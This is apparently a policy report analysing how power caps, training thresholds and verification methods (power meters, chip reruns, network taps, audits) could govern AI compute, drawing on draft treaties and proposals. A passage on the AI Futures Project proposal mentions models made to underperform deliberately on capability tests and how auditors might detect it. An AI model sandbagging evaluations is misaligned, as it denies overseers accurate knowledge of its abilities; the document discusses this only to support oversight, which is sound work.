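The power pattern of an RL run at the site's meter would depend on how the operator assigns the chips. If all of them alternated between generating rollouts and updating weights, the meter might show slow changes in power between phases. A cycle of several minutes would be far too slow for the detector that Kimpson and colleagues built, but even a meter averaging over a minute might record it. In asynchronous RL, this alternation would largely disappear because rollouts and weight updates would run at the same time. These expectations are reasonable given how the systems work, but the four studies don't test them.

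The power draw of the chips updating the weights might still rise and fall every second while they are busy. In the earlier example of a 500 MW RL run, these chips would draw 100 MW, so a 30% drop in their power would be about 30 MW, amid the irregular fluctuations of a much larger inference load. Kimpson and colleagues could still detect simulated training when it made up half of the load, but they didn't test a smaller group of chips that trained in bursts while the rest produced rollouts.

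Their closest test was a simulated asynchronous run, which the three classifiers detected in 47%, 59% and 100% of the traces. But the researchers simulated this as training with irregular timing, without a separate group of chips generating rollouts. The 100% result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would detect a real RL run.

| Study | Largest system tested | Inference tested | Asynchronous training | RL rollouts |
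|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated data center | simulated serving | simulated, 47–100% caught | no |
| Rahman and Tajdari | one server with 8 chips | many models, but not many users at once | none listed | none listed |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | one chip | prefill only | no | no |
| Kimpson | one chip | one small model | no | no |

The lack of tests at a real data center is almost as serious. Rahman and Tajdari detected training on eight-chip servers at least 99.6% of the time by reading counters on each chip. They expect training across many servers to be distinctive too, but a meter for the whole site would measure thousands of chips together, along with cooling, power conversion and any batteries.

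Measurements on a single chip can't settle the question either. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370, because the chip had no other chips to wait for. The much larger swing that Kimpson and colleagues rely on should appear only when many chips work together. They plan to measure real training on several chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

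### What follows for the two sides

Critics of power caps now have a plausible way to target pre-training without limiting everything else. If a fast meter really caught 96% of violations, a fine of about 4% of the gain from cheating would be enough to deter relabeling, by the earlier formula.

But the 96% comes from simulated operators who weren't trying to hide anything, and it applies to synchronous training. A rule that relied on this rhythm would restrict pre-training more effectively than RL, which would give developers another reason to move computing into RL, where meter evidence is weakest. Critics who want a narrow limit on training still have to explain how it would handle rollouts.

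Defenders can no longer say that a power meter can't provide more information, though they can still argue that a cap covers rollouts too. Whoever installs a meter for a cap could, on the same visit, install one that takes several readings per second, which should cost little extra.

The faster meter would reveal somewhat more about the operator's business, including when it trains and perhaps how its runs perform. Probes on individual chips would be more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. An operator might accept a meter at the edge of its site but refuse a probe on every chip, even though experiments currently support the probes better.

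## How much computing a megawatt allows

Limiting a data center's power limits its computing only loosely, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies widely. A verifier who knows how much energy a site used can therefore estimate only roughly how much computing it did. A cap sets an upper limit on computing, but that limit rises every year as chips become more energy-efficient.

### Why the energy per operation varies

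A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and the amount of switching depends on the work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, a 25-fold range.

Most of that range comes from the number format. The format that used the most energy per operation, with 32 bits, took about 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least, with 8 bits. The values of the numbers also changed the energy by a factor of nearly two.

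Moving data also takes energy. It made only a 4% difference in this test, because the chip did a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetched. But reading from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from memory on the chip, so the difference should be larger when a model writes an answer token by token, which requires fetching much more data per operation.

A chip's switching energy rises with the square of its voltage, so a chip running 10% above its normal voltage uses about 1.5 times as much energy per operation as one running 10% below it. Kimpson and colleagues took this figure from general chip physics because they couldn't control the A100's clock speed and voltage.

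Newer chips need less energy for the same operation. The A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per 16-bit operation. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 can perform up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, which is about 0.7 picojoules per operation. This comparison somewhat overstates the H100's advantage, because its figure is a peak rating and the A100's are measurements.

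### What an energy reading can't rule out

Suppose an operator declares how much computing it did, and a verifier has confirmed by other means that this work ran. The verifier also has a trustworthy energy reading and wants to know whether anything else ran. Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of undeclared computing that the verifier can't rule out from the reading, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. That capacity is the most operations the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format.

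The reading is the sum of three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + undeclared operations × energy per undeclared operation + overhead

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀

Here C is the number of operations and r is the average energy per operation, with subscripts d for declared work and u for undeclared work. The overhead E₀ is the energy the machine uses regardless of its work, for example through leakage and cooling. The verifier knows E and C_d, but only ranges for r_d, r_u and E₀. An energy reading that fits the declared work at a high energy per operation therefore also fits the same work at a low energy per operation plus some undeclared work.

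Dividing that spare energy by the lowest possible energy per undeclared operation gives an upper limit on the undeclared work. As a fraction of the machine's capacity C_max, it is:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_u + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_u × C_max)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the ends of the range for its energy per operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead. The limit rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about its energy.

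But more declared work also leaves the chip less time for undeclared work. This sets a time limit of (1 − h) × γ, where γ is the chip's speed in the undeclared work's number format divided by its speed in the declared work's format. The bound on β is the highest value that the smaller of the two limits reaches as h varies.

For an A100 doing declared work in 16-bit numbers, the worst case is when that work takes up 42% of capacity. The declared work contributes 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90, and the overhead contributes 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The time limit is also 1.16, which is the remaining 0.58 of capacity multiplied by 2, because the chip's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit operations. This doubling is also why β can exceed 1.

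The figure of 1.16 was calculated with every unknown at its least favorable value, a combination that may not be physically possible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of real runs that used nearly the same energy, one doing only the declared work and the other doing more. The extra work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity without raising the energy reading enough to cause an alarm. For this chip, the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

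The verifier can reduce β with more information or with assumptions about the undeclared work. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, besides the energy reading | β at most |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from repeating it on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work needs at least as much energy per operation as two language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
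| The chip was never cold and idle, which narrows the range for overhead | 0.059 |

The last figure is much less reassuring than it looks, because repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for finding it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what a dishonest operator would do, which the verifier can't simply check.

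It may be more realistic to assume that an operator secretly training a frontier model would use 16-bit numbers, since Kimpson and colleagues consider training one in 8-bit integers unpromising. If the verifier assumes this and knows only the declared format, β is at most 0.66.

At the scale of a data hall, these fractions represent a large amount of computing. At full utilization, the 100 MW H100 hall could do about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If a β of 0.41 applied to that hall, the verifier could miss about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, as much as the whole 90-day run in the original calculation. Even with a β of 0.059, it could miss 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

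It is unknown whether the fractions apply to such a hall. Kimpson and colleagues tested only A100s, one at a time, and read the energy from a counter inside the chip. An outside meter would add uncertainty about cooling and power conversion, though a verifier might learn more from the timing of the power draw than from total energy.

The result weakens the case for enforcing a FLOP limit with a power meter alone. It matters less for a power cap, which limits power draw directly.

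### The upper limit on computing

A power cap limits an operator's computing to its energy allowance multiplied by the best operations per joule it can get. If every watt of the 100 MW hall went into H100s running at their peak rate, the hall would perform 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is five times the 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the original calculation, which allowed for other equipment and 40% utilization.

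The hall's theoretical limit doubles again with 8-bit numbers, to ten times the practical estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one.

Operators can't get close to that limit. Chips account for only about 40% of the power in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. An operator that eliminated all other power use could run at most 2.5 times as many chips. But a government that sets a cap has to allow for some improvement in utilization and number formats, as well as for better chips.

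### How a frozen cap erodes

If chips do 1.3 times as much work per watt each year, computing under a fixed power cap grows by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2, in three years. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, effective computing grows by a factor of (1.3 × 3)³, or about 59, over the same period.

The hardware figure is well supported. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the 16-bit performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Their figure includes the power used by cooling and other site equipment, but nearly all of the gain came from new chips. Epoch AI's estimates for chips alone are similar, ranging from a factor of 1.26 a year, or a doubling every three years, in *Trends in machine learning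 hardware* to 1.4 a year in a more recent estimate.

Pilz and colleagues' figure of 1.34 also suggests that the sixfold yearly growth in Huxiu's frozen build-out is too high. That estimate includes a factor of about 2 a year, attributed mainly to more efficient chips. But they report that the largest training runs were also getting 1.4 times longer each year, and 1.34 × 1.4 is about 1.9. Runs can't keep getting longer, so with algorithms improving threefold a year, effective computing under a freeze would grow by a factor of about 1.34 × 3, or 4, a year.

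The algorithm figure is far less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.83 a year, close to the threefold rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, including improvements after pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

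| Assumption | Chips, per year | Algorithms, per year | Computing after three years | Effective computing after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple illustration | 1.3× | 3× | 2.2× | 59× |
| Low end of both ranges | 1.25× | 2× | 2.0× | 16× |
| Halving every 8 months | 1.34× | 2.83× | 2.4× | 54× |
| Ho's best guess | 1.34× | 10× | 2.4× | 2,400× |
| High end of both ranges | 1.43× | 50× | 2.9× | 370,000× |

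The last row compounds the extreme of a very uncertain estimate for three years, so it isn't a plausible forecast. It mainly shows that a government can predict fairly well how much computing a frozen cap will allow, but has little idea what developers will be able to do with that computing.

Some of the faster estimates also measure something different from progress at the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly developers reduce the computing needed to match an existing capability. They can do this partly by distillation, which doesn't help a developer trying to build the strongest model.

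The catch-up rate is still the relevant one for a government that wants to keep a particular capability out of reach. Under a 1 GW cap, the 5 GW training run in the earlier example would take 450 days, too long to be worthwhile. One year of chip improvements would cut that to about 336 days, and three years would cut it to 187. If algorithms had also improved threefold each year over those three years, a developer could match the result in about a week.

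A freeze might slow algorithmic progress. In experiments Ho discusses, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If many improvements work like this, some of the measured progress came from developers using more computing, and that part would fade if computing stopped growing.

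But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred million times less than a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Ho also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computing, and he attributes the improvement more to better data. A power cap would do less to prevent that kind of progress, although producing synthetic data takes computing too.

Hardware gains might also arrive more slowly than the table assumes, because an operator under a frozen cap has to replace old chips to benefit from new ones. If it starts with the latest chips and each year replaces those that use a third of its power, its computing grows to about 1.8 times its original level in three years, instead of 2.4 times. But a cap would also make efficient chips more valuable, which might lead operators to replace them sooner and chip makers to improve them faster.

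### Growth when power can expand

A power cap prevents most of the growth in computing, even though it weakens as chips become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading supercomputers doubled each year while their performance grew 2.5 times. At that rate, computing grows about 16 times in three years, compared with 2.4 times if power is frozen.

Some companies have expanded faster. OpenAI tripled its data-center power in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Three years of fourfold growth would increase computing 64-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the record power capacity for a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

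Better algorithms would help developers with or without a power cap, so they make the cap matter less. Suppose that each year a developer's computing would grow 2.5-fold without a cap and its algorithms improve threefold. After three years of frozen power, the developer has as much effective computing as it would have had after about two years and one month without the freeze, a delay of about 11 months.

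The delay is only about 7 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and about 14 months if they improve twofold. For a company that would otherwise expand as fast as OpenAI, it is about 16 months if algorithms improve threefold a year. The real delay would be shorter if the developer diverted power from serving users to training, but longer if the freeze slowed algorithmic progress.

Supporters of a cap could reasonably want a delay of around a year, but it is much less than they might expect from a rule that stops all growth in power for three years.

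### Whether the gains favor training or inference

Recent hardware has improved more for inference. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Part of both increases came from buying more chips, but the ratio between them suggests that each unit of arithmetic supported almost 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier.

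Arithmetic speed doesn't usually limit a model writing an answer. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Nvidia racks running a very large model. Based on the specifications, the newer rack should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar, but it did up to 2.31 times as much, largely because its bigger memory allowed a more efficient arrangement of the model. The gain per watt could be different.

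Algorithms aren't clearly improving faster for either training or inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make inference about 3 times as efficient each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That is close to the older estimate for training but well below Ho's best guess.

Cheaper inference would soften a power cap's effect on users. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects demand to outpace supply, but it also expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones soon. Everyday users might therefore get better answers from the same number of megawatts, even as agents and other heavy uses became more expensive.

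The same gains also speed up rollouts. If rollouts take 80% of an RL run's chip time and become 1.8 times as fast, the same chips can do about 1.5 times as many training steps. A hardware trend that favors inference therefore doesn't necessarily favor serving users over training new models.

### Shrinking or adjusting the cap

To keep computing constant as chips improve, a government would have to lower the cap by about 25% a year. A 1 GW allowance would fall to about 750 MW after one year and 420 MW after three. An operator that kept its old chips would lose 58% of its computing over those three years. One that replaced a third of them each year would still lose almost a quarter, because its chips would on average be less efficient than the newest ones.

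A government could put these cuts in a fixed schedule, but it would have to correct the schedule from time to time. If it assumed that efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.34 a year, and the true rate were at either end of Pilz and colleagues' interval, computing after three years would be about 20% above or below the target. After ten years, it could be half the target or nearly double.

Keeping effective computing constant would require far deeper cuts. With threefold algorithmic progress, a 1 GW cap would have to fall to about 15 MW in three years. The figure would be 0.4 MW at Ho's best guess and 52 MW at the low end of his range. Users could in principle keep today's level of service if inference became more efficient just as quickly. But there would be no room for the growth in use that forecasters expect, and operators would have to switch off most of their chips.

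Such a schedule would be almost impossible to write into law, because the required cap depends so heavily on a rate that researchers can't measure well. Across the pre-training estimates that Ho collected, the error ranges run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

A government could handle the hardware part more directly by limiting chips according to their performance instead of their power. It would give each type of chip a rating in operations per second, multiply the rating by the number of chips, and limit the total. A more efficient chip would use up more of the allowance, so the limit wouldn't loosen as chips improved. The verifier would need a register of chips, as it would for a power cap, and the power meter would still help reveal chips missing from it.

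The difficulty would then be choosing the rating. If officials rated chips by their 16-bit speed, manufacturers could concentrate on 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, which the rating would not measure. If officials used the fastest format, the rating would overstate a chip's speed on work that needs greater precision. Either rating would leave out memory and the links between chips, which account for much of the recent improvement in inference.

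## Rules that limit training and inference separately

A rule that restricts training but not inference would spare users most of the burden of a power cap. But someone must decide which work counts as training, and operators may lie about it. How well the rule works depends on what the verifier must know and how much an operator can gain by mislabeling work. Under a plain power cap, the verifier needs to know only the total power, and operators gain nothing by mislabeling work.

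### Thresholds on training runs

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their draft treaty has three thresholds for the total computing in a training run:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the treaty bans post-training, which is any training after a model's pre-training. This includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty.
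- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans all training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

These thresholds are far below the frontier. About 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. By the H100 arithmetic, the 100 MW hall would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours. Spread over 90 days, the same run would need only about 450 kW, so no power cap high enough to allow a public service could prevent such a run.

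Scher and colleagues therefore want to monitor chips. They measure a cluster's size in H100-equivalents, each matching the 16-bit speed of one H100. They would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. These chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster would be a poor way to break the ban.

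The draft also closes the loophole of switching number formats. Officials would count the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher.

### Keeping existing models in service

Under the draft, operators could use declared chips to keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared work. If they still couldn't tell whether a facility was training models, the facility would have to switch off its chips.

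Under the MIRI draft, users would therefore lose service if inspectors couldn't tell training from inference in a 100 MW hall, because the hall would have to shut down. A power cap would let it keep serving them. The draft requires the shutdown because its threshold is so low that an operator training secretly overnight could break the ban before inspectors had finished investigating an alarm.

Another tool in the draft would make a false label less useful by letting inspectors require slow network cables in halls that serve users. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so an operator couldn't efficiently pre-train a large model in such a hall, whatever it called the hall. Inspectors would have to check the cables regularly, but they wouldn't need to know what each chip was computing.

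A data hall can generate rollouts even with slow network links, as contributors to INTELLECT-2 did over ordinary internet connections. The operator would still need a cluster to update the weights, and the treaty's thresholds would apply to that cluster. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into distributed training, although the INTELLECT-2 method is already public.

The draft lists reinforcement learning as a form of training, but its definition of a training run doesn't mention rollouts, so an operator could argue that only the weight updates count. Excluding rollouts would weaken a limit in FLOP less than one in megawatts, because rollouts make up only about a quarter of an RL run's arithmetic if the developer trains on every token. Inspectors would also see all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, which should reveal heavy use of rollouts or synthetic data.

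The draft allows less physical access to military and intelligence facilities and uses more automated checks there instead, which could be a bigger weakness. States might not sign without this concession, but a state would also be most likely to hide a forbidden run at these facilities.

### What unlimited inference adds to a limited model

A training threshold protects people only if developers can't get the same abilities through more inference. If Ord's rule of thumb holds, enough inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as capable as one trained with 10²⁷, which would make the MIRI thresholds largely ineffective.

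While a fellow in MIRI's program, Ruiloba Portilla tested this with public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). On a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 25, but his token counts differ by a factor of only about 14.

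By either figure, developers can train a model with a tenth of the compute if they use much more for inference. But he also found that scores leveled off as models used more tokens, and that models with more training did better at every token budget. Extra inference therefore seems unlikely to raise a model from 10²⁴ to the equivalent of 10²⁷. The data are limited, though, and most of the training figures for closed models are estimates.

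He is more worried about synthetic data. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 per year, although the rate varied greatly between levels. If reasoning becomes that much cheaper, developers can use existing models to write large amounts of training data for new ones. He can't tell from his data whether they are already doing this in repeated cycles.

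Scher and colleagues accept that a training limit isn't enough once a model is dangerous to run. In their draft, they assume that models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. If a government waited until models could do substantial AI research, it would also have to monitor what users and researchers did with them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and possibly infeasible.

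### Limiting the total for training and the rate for inference

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would limit inference as well. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay on keeping AI under human control, he proposes two limits:

- 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computing that goes into a model's output, including its training
- 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the rate at which an AI system runs

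The second limit equals the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 140 MW. By the earlier serving estimate, such a cluster could run 39,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at once. The limit is meant to restrain an AI that might otherwise improve itself very quickly. It applies to each connected system rather than to a company's whole fleet.

Keep the Future Human also compares AI with human thought, which makes the limit look much stricter. It gives 560 trillion FLOP per token for the original GPT-4 and about 7 tokens per second for human thinking. At those rates, a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow about 25,000 copies of GPT-4 at human speed. But by the rule of 2 FLOP per weight, GPT-4 would have to use 280 trillion weights for every token. The FLOP figure is probably a thousand times too high, in which case the limit would allow about 25 million copies at peak efficiency.

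Together, the two limits reduce what an operator can gain from relabeling. An operator that declares a training run as inference escapes the limit on total compute but not the limit on rate. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the disguised run could reach about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, roughly three times the legal total for training. With a training threshold alone, the run could be as large as the operator's clusters allowed.

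This protection depends on what counts as one system. An operator might divide a run between clusters and declare each cluster a separate service. Aguirre proposes on-chip controls that limit which other chips a chip can connect to, which would make it harder to split a pre-training run this way. Generating rollouts requires much less communication than pre-training, so an operator could more plausibly present the chips doing it as unrelated services.

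### Counting everything behind a model

Aguirre's accounting covers rollouts and synthetic data more fully than the MIRI draft does. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he works backward from a model's output through every computation that could have changed it. The training total includes the computing used to prepare data. If a small model learned from a larger one's answers, its total also includes the larger model's training.

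Under this approach, ten developers using the same DeepSeek-R1 answers would each count all the computing used to produce those answers and to train DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax would likewise have to add Claude's training to the total for any model it had trained on Claude's answers. A developer could no longer stay under the limit by having another company do the compute-heavy work.

But the verifier would need the history of all the training data, including data from other companies and countries. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the input, which gives operators a new label to abuse. A company could pay people to lightly edit model-written text and claim that the count should start again. It could also leave out trial models that people had chosen to discard, even if it had learned a lot from them.

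Aguirre relies mainly on the chips for enforcement. Clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would report to an outside authority and need its regular permission to continue. He thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues disagree, at least where the operator is a capable state. They expect such a state could bypass today's security features, and they cite an estimate that developing features that could withstand it would take two to five years.

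Both could be right, because a company that fears prosecution is easier to control than a state that owns the building and can take apart the chips inside. A national version of Aguirre's limits could therefore take effect well before an international one.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A government could also require operators to use their computing for certain purposes, instead of prohibiting others. The forecasting group AI Futures Project took this approach in 2026, a week after the open letter on pacing AI research. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that AI companies use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with them.

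An operator with 1 GW would have to use 700 MW for customers and 250 MW for safety research, leaving 50 MW for everything else. This would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If power use is proportional to spending, its customers would get more than two and a half times as much capacity. A power cap tends to have the opposite effect, since operators can protect training by cutting off users.

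A minimum share doesn't limit the total, however. If the operator grew from 1 GW to 3 GW, its 5% would grow from 50 MW to 150 MW. It would also have a new reason to build data centers for customers, because every 20 MW it added would let it use another 1 MW to develop models.

The government could respond by changing the shares. AI Futures Project wants auditors to test companies' unreleased models and officials to adjust the minimums if capabilities rise too fast. A company might make its models do badly on these tests to avoid stricter rules. To detect this, the proposal calls for training the models briefly on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and searching the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

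To check the customer share, auditors need to know who received the output, but not whether it later changed any weights. A company could evade this check by paying an outside firm to generate rollouts and send them back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' exchanges. These bans would also stop a company from answering a customer and keeping a copy of the exchange to train its next model, but only if auditors could trace where its training data came from.

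The auditors would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, backed by whistleblower protections and possibly harsh penalties. This seems feasible for a few American companies under one government. Putting Chinese auditors inside an American laboratory, or American auditors inside a Chinese one, would be much harder.

The safety share would instead discourage false labels by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from research done under it. Auditors can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much of it serves both purposes. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. The company would still gain something if it published late or left out important details, so the proposal would start with a small share, such as 5%,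 to test whether the requirement works.

If a government needed to act immediately, it could raise the customer share to 100%, which would leave companies no computing power for new training. They could still stockpile data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

### Limiting which models do AI research

Another option in the proposal is to let companies use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. A company could then train a new model but not immediately use thousands of copies of it to design the next one. Training thresholds do not address the danger of using a new model this way.

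Auditors would have to know which model did a task and whether the task was AI research. An operator could gain quite a lot by passing off research on a new training method as ordinary programming. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference with practice, but nobody has tried it at this scale. The rule would be a small burden on a company if models improved slowly and a much larger one if they improved fast, so people who disagree about the speed of progress might still agree to the rule.

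The group presents all of this as tentative, after less than a week of work. In principle, it would prefer to limit risk itself, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. That would let companies with good safeguards move faster. But assessors could disagree widely about the risk, while auditors checking a percentage have something definite to measure.

The proposal mentions limits on computing hardware only in passing. It lists the supply of computing power among the things a government could target, and it says that countries that agree to a pause before they have prepared for verification might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. Even a group that favors detailed rules on computing therefore falls back on a blunt limit when nobody can check whether those rules are being followed.

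### Checking the work that operators declare

Each of these rules requires a way to check an operator's declarations. Baker and colleagues describe six ways, which they call layers because states could combine them. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips record what they run | unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
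| Network taps | devices copy the data passing between chips and look for undeclared work | devices and analysis still in development |
| Power and other sensors | sensors estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun some of the declared work | needs new sensors, secure clusters and tests against cheating |
| Whistleblower programs | staff report violations | could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
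| Interviews | inspectors question staff | could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | agencies collect evidence themselves | already in use; effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues designed these layers for thousands of chips working for several months. By the H100 arithmetic, 5,000 chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is 16 times MIRI's highest threshold. Methods that work well for frontier training could therefore miss smaller runs that the MIRI draft would ban.

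Rerunning declared work can be surprisingly cheap for large violations. Suppose an operator secretly trains on 200 MW for 90 days and declares the work as inference. That is about 39 million hours of work on eight-chip servers. If the verifier reruns a random share q of the declared hours, and each rerun of a false hour exposes it with probability d, the chance of missing all k false hours is approximately:

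chance of missing the violation = e^(−q × d × k)

If the verifier reruns one hour in a million, and a rerun of a false hour exposes it only one time in ten, the verifier has about a 2% chance of missing the violation. For a 1 GW operator, this would take fewer than 200 reruns over the 90 days.

The small number of reruns is misleading because the calculation assumes that the operator must fabricate the declared work. A clever operator would instead do the work more efficiently than the verifier expects. For example, it might declare 800 MW of inference but use better software to produce the same answers with 500 MW. Every rerun would then confirm the declared answers, while 300 MW remained free for secret training. To detect this, verifiers would have to know how efficiently the operator could do the work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

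Rerunning also can't show that an RL rollout was falsely declared as a customer's answer, so the method is much better at finding hidden pre-training than at enforcing limits on RL.

The methods ready now rely mostly on people. These methods are a weaker check on a secret military project than on a company, because the state chooses the project's staff and can punish them.

### A training limit inside a power cap

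The weaknesses of these rules suggest using a power cap as an outer limit, with a stricter limit on training inside it. Suppose an operator may draw 1 GW in total and use at most 200 MW of it for training. If the verifier can't detect any false labels, the operator can secretly train on the whole 1 GW. The excess is then 800 MW:

largest excess = power cap − training limit

Without the cap, an operator with 1 GW that tripled its power each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, would have 9 GW after two years. If it falsely labeled training as inference, it could train on 8.8 GW more than the rule allowed.

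By the H100 arithmetic, the legal 200 MW run would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and the illegal 1 GW run about 2.2 × 10²⁷. If the training limit failed completely, the run would therefore be five times as large, or 45 times as large at 9 GW.

The following table compares the rules for an operator with 1 GW.

| Rule | What the verifier must know | What a false label can gain |
|---|---|---|
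| Power cap alone | total power | nothing |
| Training limit of 200 MW alone | total training power | 800 MW now, more as the operator grows |
| Paired limits in Keep the Future Human | all computing behind a model, and the speed of each system | about three times the training limit in a year, per system |
| Customer share of 70% | who received the output | up to 700 MW now, more as the operator grows |
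| Power cap with a training limit of 200 MW | total power and training power | at most 800 MW |

The combination is also fairer to users than a cap alone. In the earlier example of a 500 MW cap, the operator kept its 300 MW training run and left its users only 100 MW. If the government had limited training to 200 MW, an honest operator would have had 300 MW for users and other work. A minimum share for customers could prevent the operator from using that power for its own research.

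A separate training limit would also let a government restrict training further without reducing service to customers, which a plain cap cannot do. If the government cut the training limit from 200 MW to 100 MW and left the total cap at 1 GW, the operator could use the other 100 MW to serve customers.

Users would still lose the growth that the cap prevented. A government could raise the cap to meet their demand, but every megawatt it added would also be available for secret training. Raising the cap from 1 GW to 3 GW while keeping the training limit at 200 MW would increase the largest possible excess over that limit from 800 MW to 2,800 MW. More efficient chips would have a similar effect even if the cap stayed the same.

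How high the cap could safely be depends on how bad a single violation would be. A government that feared a gradual loss of control over the pace of AI might tolerate a small chance of one 1 GW run, and could then set the cap higher than it would without a training limit. A government that thought one such run could cause a catastrophe would want the cap below 1 GW however good its inspectors were, so users would gain much less from combining the cap with a training limit.

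Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a possible outer limit measured in chips. The treaty's governing council could limit how many AI chips the world produced each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. This is meant to stop a country from building up chips under the treaty and then leaving it to train a dangerous model quickly. AI Futures Project has the same worry about any long international slowdown in which computing power keeps growing. An outer limit would therefore be useful even if everyone labeled their work honestly, because it would restrict what they could do if the agreement collapsed.

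### Gaps in the combined rule

The 800 MW ceiling applies to one operator. Ten operators, each with a 1 GW cap and a 200 MW training limit, would together have 8 GW of other capacity. One of them could rent some of that capacity from the others, much as Anthropic rents a whole site from SpaceXAI, and declare the work as inference. Officials would have to count rented capacity toward the limits of the company that used it, and might still need a national cap in case several companies worked together.

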